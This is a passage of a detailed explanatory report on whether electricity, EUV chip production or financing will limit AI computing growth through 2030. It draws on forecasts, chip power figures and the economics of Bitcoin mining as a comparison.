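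Lower precision does little to change whether chip fabrication or electricity is the limit, because it raises computation per wafer and per watt together. For this reason, EPRI notes that a switch to 8-bit training might increase total training computation instead of reducing power demand. Precision also has little room to fall further, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and models tend to lose accuracy as their numbers get coarser.

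### Why each chip draws more power

Smaller transistors raise computation per wafer by more than computation per watt. The energy to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. If a new process makes every dimension 30% smaller, each transistor has 70% of its old capacitance and 49% of its old area.

Until the mid-2000s, voltage fell along with size, so the energy per switch dropped to 0.7³, or 0.34. Designers could then run the clock 43% faster without increasing the power drawn by each square centimeter:

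0.34 × 1.43 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1

Voltage has since almost stopped falling. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) notes that energy per switch still declines with each process, but only because capacitance does. With the voltage fixed, the same 30% shrink gives

0.7 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1.43

so each square centimeter draws 43% more power even if the clock is no faster. The wafer holds about twice as many transistors, and each watt can switch only 1.43 times as many of them.

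Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current when they are off. To run a chip fast at a lower voltage, designers would have to lower the threshold voltage at which its transistors turn on. But even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the threshold. Processors now run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5. Running at 0.5 volts would cut switching energy roughly in half.

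The H100 has one large processor die and draws 700 watts, while the B300 has two and draws 1,400, so the power per die didn't change. Rubin also has two large dies but draws 2,300 watts, or 1,150 per die.

If Rubin and the B300 get the same number of working dies from a wafer, Rubin provides 3.5 times as much 8-bit computation per wafer but only 2.1 times as much per watt, so a country short of wafers gains more from Rubin than a country short of power does. A gigawatt powers 174,000 to 217,000 Rubin chips, compared with 286,000 to 357,000 B300s. With fewer chips per gigawatt, the estimate of three EUV machines per gigawatt of yearly chip production would fall to about two, and the same chip factories would use up new power connections faster.

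The 2,300-watt figure comes from press reports. At Rubin's original rating of 1,800 watts, a wafer's power needs would rise by 29% instead of 64%.

### When to retire an old chip

A power shortage gives owners a reason to replace chips that still work. According to EPRI, a large cluster uses about 1,500 watts per H100, so a 100 MW data center can hold about 67,000 of them. If overhead stays proportional to chip power, the same site could instead hold about 20,000 Rubin chips, which would do as much 8-bit computation as 179,000 H100s.

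Dividing the earlier revenue figure by the number of H100-equivalents in a gigawatt shows that an AI cloud earns about $14,000 a year from each one. The replacement would therefore add about $1.6 billion a year in revenue. At Foxconn's prices, the new hardware would depreciate by about $0.8 billion a year, so the owner would gain from the replacement if computing prices hold.

Computing prices may fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If the price of computing fell at the same rate, about a third a year, the upgrade would bring in $4.1 billion in extra revenue over five years, and the hardware would cost $3.9 billion. The owner would barely break even, before counting the cost of new cooling and the revenue lost while the site is closed.

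If the owner had enough power for a second site, they would put the Rubin chips there and keep the H100s running. The H100s would earn about $930 million a year and use about $73 million of electricity. Computing prices could fall by 92% before the electricity cost more than the H100s earned, which would take over six years if prices fell by a third each year. The cost of repairs and staff would lead an owner to shut them down somewhat earlier. Bitcoin miners also compare earnings with electricity costs to decide when to switch off a machine.

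When new chips are scarce, operators also keep old ones running. A shipment of 20,000 Rubin chips adds 179,000 H100-equivalents in a new building but only 112,000 if it replaces H100s. A buyer with an empty building and power can therefore usually pay more for the shipment than one who would use it to replace H100s.

So far there is little sign that companies are retiring chips early. SpaceX's Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, still had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, and Anthropic was using it. EPRI expects companies to move old training clusters to other work because the hardware costs too much to leave idle. Nvidia says its customers are trying to get more output from a fixed power budget (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA touts Blackwell's AI efficiency gains in racks*). That is a reason to replace old chips, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the replacements.

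If retiring chips early becomes common, a power shortage will increase the demand for new chips, because owners would need new wafers to get more computing from the electricity they already have.

### Why efficiency may not reduce power use

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use by making coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call the extra use a rebound. A partial rebound cancels some of the energy saved. If the rebound is larger than the saving, total energy use rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

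*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a rebound, an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand. Demand is elastic if a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by more than 1%. But elastic demand isn't enough for total power use to rise when electricity is only 7% of the cost of computing. A 30% gain in computation per watt then lowers the total cost by only

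7% × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.30) ≈ 1.6%

Power use would rise only if this small price cut from electricity savings increased the demand for computing by more than 30%, which would take an implausibly high elasticity of about 16.

New chips can have a larger effect because they also reduce the cost of hardware, which is most of the total cost. Where power is the limit, operators use every watt they save to run more chips, so total power use doesn't fall until the chips run out. EPRI similarly warns that a breakthrough in efficiency could speed up the growth of computing instead of slowing the growth of power demand.

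The evidence on AI is consistent with a large rebound but doesn't prove one. The IEA reports that the power used per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Even so, data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and the agency expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use by 2030. Ostrovsky finds that larger models and growing demand outweigh the savings. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026.

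We don't know how many of those people came because computing got cheaper. If the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar were the only reason that sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the elasticity would be about 2.3. But AI models also became much more useful, which would have attracted customers even if prices hadn't fallen, so the true elasticity is probably lower and could be below one.

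*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds an elasticity above one in a simulation, where customers more than double their use when the price of AI output halves. This result follows from the model's assumptions about customers and doesn't show how real customers behave.

Data centers have also increased their workload much faster than their electricity use. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites a period, mostly before the AI boom, when workload rose by 340% and energy use by only 20–70%.

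Other costs can limit a rebound too. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that even when AI can check work cheaply, companies may not order many more checks if people still have to review the results. The same could hold for other uses of AI where human time costs more than computing.

### The physical room left

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

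k × T × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, or some 250 million times as much.

Conventional chips can't get close to that minimum. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient they can become by adding up the energy used by transistors and wires. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably, and even a simple 4-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors. A real chip may switch up to 3,000, because it also needs circuits to control the calculation.

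The energy used in wires is harder to reduce. The chip has to charge wires to send a signal, and their capacitance per centimeter barely changed between 2007 and 2022. The main ways to save energy are to shorten the wires and lower the voltage.

Ho and colleagues calculated the limit many times, each time drawing a random value for each quantity from a plausible range. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency at the same precision. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

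By the same estimate, Rubin's computation per watt could still improve about 170-fold with 16-bit numbers and 300-fold with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure is higher because using shorter numbers saves less energy on real chips than the theory allows.

A 200-fold improvement would take 16 years at 40% a year and 23 years at 26%. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that physical limits are already making further gains harder and more expensive. Rubin's small gain with 16-bit numbers supports that view, but EPRI doesn't expect the theoretical limits to matter for at least another decade. Progress could slow well before then, as it did around 2000, when the time computers took to double in efficiency rose from about 1.6 to 2.6 years.

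Even the full 200-fold gain would cover less than six years of AI's 2.5-fold annual growth if the power supply stopped growing and chips reached the limit immediately.

Unconventional chips might increase computation per watt further. Reversible circuits would recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat, so Landauer's minimum would not apply to them in the same way. Analog chips represent numbers as amounts of charge or current instead of strings of bits. *Predictive first-principles simulations* describes a design that uses two transistors and a capacitor for the basic step of multiplying and adding. Its main advantage is needing far fewer transistors than a digital circuit, which uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules on the logic for that step alone. However, noise limits the precision of analog chips, and converting their results to digital form uses some of the energy they save.

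## Which limit do forecasts for 2030 expect to bind?

In 2024, the most detailed forecast of AI's growth to 2030 identified electricity as the tightest limit, ahead of chips. Analysts who have since studied chip factories more closely mostly expect chips to be the limit by about 2028. Part of the disagreement arises because some forecasts consider a single training run and others consider all of the world's AI computing. Some people in the industry think a lack of money will limit growth before either chips or power does.

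### Epoch AI's forecast of 2024

The computation used in the largest AI training runs was growing about fourfold a year in 2024. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 400 times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examines whether this growth could continue by estimating the largest run that power, chips, training data and communication delay would each allow.

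To find out how much power such a run needs, they started with Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. They expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and training to last three times as long. A run 5,000 times as large would then need about 200 times as much power:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

They then estimated how much power one run could get. If American data centers grew by 15% a year, they would have 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW of that and leave 30 GW for AI. The company with the most AI power might have a third of it and use 80% of its share for one run:

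30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

The chip estimate used similar shares and assumed that production would grow by 30–100% a year.

For data, the researchers used a common rule that a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, so

training FLOP = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Ten times as much data therefore supports a run 100 times as large, which is one reason the range for data is so wide.

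Communication delay limits a training run because the model processes batches of training data one after another, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order. A nine-month run has time for only a limited number of batches, however many chips it uses.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
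| Power at several American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | Nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power came out tighter than chips largely because the researchers were more cautious about it. They counted only American power but the whole world's chips, and they assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and analysts predicted. Converting their chip estimate to gigawatts shows how much difference this made. An H100 needs 1,700 watts including its share of the site's other equipment, and they expected the same computing to need a quarter of that in 2030. Their central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for one run would therefore need

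100 million × 1,700 W ÷ 4 ≈ 43 GW

If one training run used 26% of the world's chips, powering all the world's chips would take more than 160 GW. The researchers expected American data centers to have only 30 GW for AI, so even if the United States had just half of the chips, it could power fewer than half of its share.

They acknowledged that power might be "more malleable" than chip supply. Many companies can build power plants, and the United States has added 100 GW before, so they thought suppliers could do it again with three to five years' notice. New chip factories, by contrast, need a lot of money and highly specialized workers. The conclusion that power would bind first therefore depended on nobody making an unusual effort to get more of it.

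### How the 2024 assumptions have held up

Companies did make that effort, and AI's power supply grew much faster than the 2024 forecast assumed.

| Assumption in 2024 | Situation by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| One campus could have 1–5 GW by 2030 | New Carlisle already has about 1.1 GW |
| American AI data centers would have about 10 GW at the end of 2026 and 30 GW in 2030 | Roughly 20–25 GW |
| The computing power of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year | About 2.5-fold |
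| One company would have a third of AI power | OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 |
| One run would get 80% of that company's share | Training used about a third of AI power in 2025 |
| A gas plant would take under two years and cost $900 per kilowatt | 5–7 years and up to $2,800 for a large plant |

The American figure for 2026, about 25 GW, is an estimate. Running all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2026 would take about 60 GW, and Epoch AI assumes that half of AI capacity is in the United States. That gives 30 GW, or about 25 GW after subtracting chips that aren't installed yet. The true number may be lower, because Everlyn and colleagues count only 56 GW for American data centers of all kinds. But even 20 GW would be twice what the 2024 forecast implied for 2026.

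The chip forecast was more accurate, as the actual growth rate falls inside its range of 1.9 to 2.9. That range combines the assumed growth in production with a 44% yearly gain in each chip's speed. The researchers also correctly identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the near-term bottlenecks. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of both, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI.

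The forecast was furthest off on how much of the computing supply one training run would get. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing, and Epoch AI's 2025 work with EPRI divides AI power evenly among training, experiments and running models. If OpenAI devoted a third of its capacity to one run, the run would get about 4% of the world's AI computing, whereas the forecast gave it 26% of America's.

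The two errors partly cancel, since 26% of 30 GW and 4% of 200 GW are both about 8 GW. A forecast of the largest run could therefore be right even if both the share and the total were wrong.

It's too early to tell whether training runs are still on the path to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Grok 4 was ahead of the fourfold trend in 2025, but Epoch AI has had little data on the leading companies' newer models.

### Newer forecasts in gigawatts

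Forecasts of electricity use usually give terawatt-hours a year, which convert to average power, while forecasts based on chips give the capacity data centers need at full load. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers would use 325–580 TWh in 2028. The lab assumed they use half their capacity on average, which implies a capacity of 74–132 GW. The table applies the same assumption to the other forecasts of electricity use.

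EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* projects that data centers will use 9–17% of American electricity in 2030, up from 4–5% today. That would be about 410–780 TWh if total use reaches 4,600 TWh. According to S&P Global, EPRI and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that American power demand from AI alone could grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030.

The highest forecasts start from chips. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the research organization RAND's estimate of up to 327 GW in 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives about 370 GW in 2031. It builds on a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of 435 GW in 2030.

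| Forecast | Covers | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawrence Berkeley (2024) | All US data centers in 2028 | 74–132 GW |
| EPRI (2026) | All US data centers in 2030 | 95–180 GW |
| IEA (2026) | All the world's data centers in 2030 | About 230 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI (2025) | US AI in 2030 | Over 50 GW |
| RAND | World AI in 2030 | Up to 327 GW |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | World AI in 2030 | 435 GW |
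| Europe 2031 | World AI in 2031 | About 370 GW |

The forecasts differ mainly in how soon growth slows. If half of the IEA's total is for AI, or about 115 GW, AI capacity would have to grow by only 18% a year from about 60 GW at the end of 2026, although it has been roughly doubling each year. RAND's upper figure requires 53% a year, and the AI Futures Project's requires 64%. An immediate drop from 100% to 18% seems unlikely without a recession or a collapse in demand for AI, so the IEA's figure is probably too low.

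The forecasts are also moving closer together. EPRI's new range is 60% higher than its previous one. Europe 2031 lowered the AI Futures Project's figure because it expects a shortage of EUV machines to slow growth in AI capacity from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold in 2031.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what power estimates include. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needs of that many chips at over 10 GW. At 700 watts each, 15 million H100s alone would draw 10.5 GW, so the estimate probably leaves out servers and cooling. With Epoch AI's overhead multiplier, the same chips need 26 GW.

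### What the chip factories could supply

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects EUV machines to be the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. By his count, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers made on TSMC's 3 nm process, 6,000 made on its 5 nm process and 170,000 memory wafers. Together, these wafers need about 2 million EUV exposures. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time can make about 590,000 exposures a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips a year takes about 3.5 machines.

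Patel estimated in March 2026 that chipmakers would have about 700 machines by the end of the decade. If they made nothing but AI chips, they could produce

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year

That figure counts new chips per year, so it isn't comparable with the totals in the table. Europe 2031 adds up the yearly figures and finds that the machines could produce 780–870 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, or 390–430 GW if half of their time goes to AI.

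ASML has raised its production plans since Patel made his estimate. He expected it to make slightly more than 100 machines a year by 2030, but it may reach about 110 in 2028. If it then stays at that rate, chipmakers will have about 750 machines by the end of 2030, enough for roughly 215 GW a year. The share of machines used for AI matters much more than these extra 50 machines.

The energy data company Enverus has a far lower forecast. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) describes its approach, which treats the growth of AI computing as depending on how much chip factories can produce. According to EnergyNow (2026), Enverus expects AI chip production to reach 25 GW a year in 2030, with a range of 18–35 GW. It expects AI chips to use about 30% of EUV exposures by then, up from 20–25% in 2025.

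Applying that 30% to Patel's 200 GW gives 60 GW, which explains most of the gap. The rest may again come from what each forecast counts in a gigawatt. The industry already made about 20 GW of AI chips in 2025, measured by site power, so 25 GW of site power in 2030 would mean almost no growth. If Enverus counts only the power of the chips themselves, its forecast equals about 62 GW of site power. Patel counts the power of whole servers but not cooling or conversion losses, which add 20–30%, so his 60 GW becomes about 75 GW of site power. The two forecasts would then be fairly close.

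Changes in how memory is made could allow more chips than either forecast suggests, but they probably won't help much before 2030. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically within each chip by the end of the decade or soon after, which would let them produce many more bits per EUV exposure. To do this, Patel notes, they would have to replace much of the other equipment in their factories.

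Powering 60–75 GW of new chips a year would still take about as much generating capacity as large turbine makers can produce annually for all their customers worldwide. Patel thinks data centers will get enough power anyway, because developers can also use engines, fuel cells, solar panels with batteries, and spare grid capacity. He counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centers. He expects about half of new data center capacity to generate its own power by the end of the decade.

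Orders still have to be filled, and Patel himself calls the shortage of electricians a huge constraint. He expects developers to ease it by having Asian factories assemble whole sections of data centers in advance. He is still probably right that power can expand faster than EUV production, because developers who can't get one kind of generator can buy another, while only ASML sells EUV machines. But the margin may be small. If chipmakers used half of their EUV machines for AI, AI chip production could exceed 100 GW a year, and power might become the tighter limit again.

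### The limit on a single training run

EPRI and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training run would need 4–16 GW in 2030. If the world has about 300 GW of AI computing by then, such a run would use 1–5% of it. The total supply of chips therefore wouldn't prevent the run, as long as one company could get enough of them.

Getting the power to one place is harder. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws 946 MW, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months. At that rate, the largest site would reach 4 GW in the second half of 2028 and 16 GW in the first half of 2030. A company that can't get that much power at one site could split a training run among several, so local power limits how the company arranges the run more than how large it can be.

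For now, the leading AI companies can grow faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and the company forecasts more than 10 GW in 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025. Suppose they start with 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples. Their share after five years would be

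20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%

The largest training runs can't keep gaining share much beyond that, so their growth would have to slow to that of total chip production. If the world's total grows more slowly than threefold, they will reach that point sooner. A shortage of EUV machines might therefore have little effect on them at first and a large effect a few years later.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now. It also predicts that natural text for training will run out around the same time, so a company with enough chips and power might still benefit less from a larger run.

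### Whether money runs out first

A gigawatt of AI computing can cost as much as $50 billion, and an article from The Information argues that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that data center demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, at a cost of almost $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that have much less cash than Amazon or Google, so money is probably a tighter limit for them than for the industry as a whole.

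The largest companies are still increasing their spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity and it couldn't spend the money in time.

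Those companies can no longer fund all their investment from their own earnings. The Next Web (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that investment by the five largest cloud companies is growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, investment would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, and that Amazon sold bonds.

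Lenders have been willing to finance AI companies with short track records. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance computing capacity for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the investment. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The other $15.2 billion pays for data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity.

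Broadcom, which helps make the chips, backs most of the chip loan by promising to cover much of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of the loan that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't. On $50 billion of debt, that difference comes to about $1.4 billion a year, more than twice the yearly electricity bill of a typical 1 GW data center.

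Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Broadcom case supports that conclusion for 2026 but is weaker evidence about 2030, because Broadcom can't guarantee unlimited amounts. Its maximum exposure is $29 billion for slightly more than 1 GW. Broadcom and its financial partners want to finance more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. On the same terms, Broadcom could owe up to about $580 billion, and lenders would have good reason to doubt that it could pay.

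Future deals may need less support because Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. Its annualized spending on computing and infrastructure was close to $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A company whose revenue covers its computing costs is a much safer borrower than one that relies on investors, although Anthropic must also pay salaries and other costs.

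Investment plans for 2027 are large enough to keep growth going. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce estimate that nine American and Chinese companies will invest $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 60%. The table extends the 2027 figure to 2030, assuming that all the money goes to AI and that each gigawatt costs $50 billion.

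| Yearly growth in investment after 2027 | Investment in 2030 | New AI capacity it could buy in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23%, as fast as cash from operations | $2.8 trillion | 56 GW |
| 60%, as in TrendForce's forecast for 2027 | $6.1 trillion | 123 GW |

If AI used 30% of EUV capacity, factories could supply 60–75 GW of chips in 2030. At 23% growth, the companies could afford slightly less than that, so money would be the tighter limit. At 60% growth, they could afford more than the factories could supply. Investment can exceed cash from operations for a few years, but only while investors believe that customers will eventually pay for the computing.

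At today's $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, customers would have to pay about $4 trillion a year for the 370 GW in Europe 2031's forecast, or nearly 7% of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn. That is possible if AI does a substantial share of their work or creates new work of similar value. If it doesn't, investors will probably stop paying for new capacity before ASML runs out of EUV machines to sell.

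## What does Bitcoin mining show about computing priced by electricity?

Bitcoin mining is the largest computing industry in which electricity is the main running cost. Miners switch their machines on and off as the price of power changes, and move them to countries where it is cheaper. But in early 2021 they were short of machines, and a few months later they were short of places to plug them in. AI companies have much less reason to care about electricity prices, because AI computing earns about 30 times as much per megawatt-hour as mining does.

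### A fixed prize

Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without a central bank. Miners' machines compete to add the next batch of payments, or block, to its public record. To win, a machine has to find a number that gives a small enough result when a scrambling formula combines it with the block's data. Guessing is the only way to find that number, so the machine makes trillions of guesses a second. The winning miner gets new bitcoins and the fees on the block's payments.

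Bitcoin's software is designed to produce one block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, it makes the puzzle harder if miners have been solving it too quickly and easier if they have been too slow. More computing therefore doesn't produce more bitcoins. Since 2024 each block has brought 3.125 new bitcoins, or about 450 a day for all miners together, and this reward halves roughly every four years.

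*A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) expresses what a miner earns as

revenue per unit of computing = bitcoin price × (new coins + fees) ÷ all miners' computing

If all miners doubled their computing, each machine would earn half as much. On November 27, 2026, the puzzle became 7.6% harder because miners had added machines. This cut each machine's revenue by about 7%, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

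### When to switch a machine off

A miner who already owns a machine should run it as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. The purchase price doesn't matter for this decision, because the miner can't get it back by switching the machine off.

Miners measure speed in petahashes per second (PH/s), where one petahash is 1,000 terahashes, or 10¹⁵ guesses. A machine that uses 20 joules per terahash draws 20 kilowatts for each PH/s, or 480 kWh a day. So

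break-even electricity price = daily revenue per PH/s ÷ (24 × joules per terahash)

If one PH/s earns $50 a day, this machine breaks even at 10.4 cents per kWh. The table gives the break-even price for three levels of efficiency. The lowest is roughly that of the Antminer S9, a popular machine from 2016.

| Daily revenue per PH/s | 20 joules per terahash | 30 joules per terahash | 100 joules per terahash |
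| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $320 (March 2021) | 66.7 cents | 44.4 cents | 13.3 cents |
| $50 (illustrative) | 10.4 cents | 6.9 cents | 2.1 cents |
| $20 (December 2026) | 4.2 cents | 2.8 cents | 0.8 cents |

The 2021 revenue is calculated from figures in The Block's *Spot prices for new bitcoin mining hardware hit five-fold premium* (2021). Miners then had a combined computing power of 160,000 PH/s and earned 900 new bitcoins a day, worth about $57,000 each. For 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that revenue had fallen to a record low of just under $20.

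At that level, many miners lose money even with good machines. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2025 survey, the *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, the median miner paid 4.5 cents per kWh, and electricity made up over 80% of miners' cash operating costs.

The fixed prize also limits how much electricity miners can pay for. At $20 per PH/s, miners together earn about $21 million a day, enough to buy a steady 19 GW at 4.5 cents per kWh. They may already use more than that. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reports that a newer Cambridge study found power use 38% above the previous estimate of 138 TWh a year. That comes to 190 TWh, or 22 GW on average, slightly more than Gartner expects AI servers to use in 2026. Unless miners now pay less for power than they did in the survey, many will have to switch off machines.

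More efficient machines don't lower this cap. If every machine needed half the electricity per guess, the same prize would pay for twice as many guesses, and miners would add machines until they used about as much power as before. Ma, Gans and Tourky (2018), in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, similarly conclude that, for a given reward, only free entry determines how many resources mining uses.

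### Testing the economics

*Bitcoin price and its marginal cost of production* (Hayes, 2018) tests whether the cost of electricity explains bitcoin's price. Each time the mining difficulty changed between June 2013 and April 2018, Hayes calculated the cost of the electricity needed to mine one bitcoin, using the average efficiency of the machines on sale and a constant price of 13.5 cents per kWh. This modeled cost accounted for 81% of the variation in bitcoin's market price, and the market price averaged 1.05 times the modeled cost.

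The close average match between bitcoin's price and its modeled cost depends on the assumed electricity price. Hayes used a rough world average for homes and businesses, but miners seek out the cheapest power. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the modeled cost would be 63% lower, and bitcoin's price would average 2.8 times that cost. The difference would have to cover machines and profit.

The correlation would be the same at any constant electricity price. It doesn't show that cost determines price, because when bitcoin's price rises, miners add machines, which makes the puzzle harder and raises the cost of mining a bitcoin. Price and cost would therefore move together even if cost had no effect on price. Hayes tested whether each series helps predict the other. Past costs helped predict the price, while past prices did not clearly help predict costs. But the test looked back only about four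 weeks, and miners often wait months for new machines, so it could easily have missed the effect of price on cost.

*An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2018) takes bitcoin's price as given and tries to predict how much computing miners will install. Mining chips can only be used for mining, so miners can't sell them to another industry if bitcoin's price collapses. Miners therefore buy only when revenue per unit of computing is high enough to cover both the machine and its electricity. The new machines then push that revenue back down. When revenue is too low to justify buying but still above the cost of electricity, miners keep running the machines they have and don't add more.

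In the model, the revenue that triggers buying falls steadily as machines improve. Each day's computing is then the larger of the previous day's computing and

total daily reward ÷ revenue per unit that triggers buying

Prat and Walter fitted this model to data from April 2011 to January 2013, when miners mostly used graphics chips, and from October 2014 to March 2017, when they used specialized ones. They left out the months between because machines improved unusually fast during the switch. With only two fitted numbers, the trigger and the rate of technical progress, the model closely tracked the network's computing power in both periods. It did worse around July 2016, when the reward halved, and after sudden jumps in bitcoin's price, when manufacturers couldn't deliver machines fast enough. The published version, Prat and Walter (2021), also finds that miners spent a significant share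 of their rewards on equipment.

The model doesn't allow computing to fall, although it fell sharply in 2018 and 2021. In *Bitcoin mining and electricity consumption*, Dai, Kou and colleagues (2021) used a model that lets miners retire machines and allows for some who buy too eagerly. In their main example, from 2018 to 2020, electricity took between 33% and 83% of mining revenue. They predicted the network's computing for five successive quarters from May 2020. Measured daily, the typical error was 9–27% in three of the quarters, but roughly 80% in the winter of 2020–21 and 65% in the summer of 2021. Their model predicted too much computing in both of those quarters. Dai and colleagues suggest this was because miners couldn't get machines in the winter and China banned mining in the summer.

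### The machine shortage of 2021

By January 2021, bitcoin's price was about eight times its March 2020 low, and miners wanted far more machines than manufacturers could make. In BusinessLIVE's *Global chip shortage hampers China's mining of bitcoin* (2021), an executive at Innosilicon, which designs mining machines, said there were "not enough chips." He expected TSMC and Samsung to favor industries whose demand they considered steadier, such as consumer electronics. In 2026, AI chip designers are in a much stronger position at TSMC than miners were then.

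CoinDesk reported that Bitmain, one of the largest makers of mining machines, raised the price of its Antminer S19 from $1,897 to $3,769 within weeks in late 2020 and had sold out through the following August. The Block found that by March 2021, resellers were asking over $12,000 for an S19 Pro ready for immediate delivery. Miners who had ordered from the same batch in November paid about $2,500.

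An S19 Pro mining machine makes 110 trillion guesses a second and draws about 3.25 kilowatts. In March 2021 it earned about $35 a day and used $3.90 of electricity at 5 cents per kWh. If conditions stayed the same, a miner who paid $2,500 for the machine would recover the money in less than three months, and one who paid $12,000 would need about 13 months. Doubling the price of electricity would have reduced the daily profit by only an eighth, so machines were the scarce input for a miner who had somewhere to put them.

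Bitcoin's price had also risen about fivefold since the autumn, which explains why buyers were willing to pay so much. But with enough chips, manufacturers would have sold many more machines, and the added competition would have reduced both mining revenue and machine prices.

### China's ban

Miners were already used to moving for cheap power. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% at the start of the rainy season to 61% at its peak, as miners moved their machines from coal-powered Xinjiang to use cheap hydropower. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) also found that China's share of world mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021.

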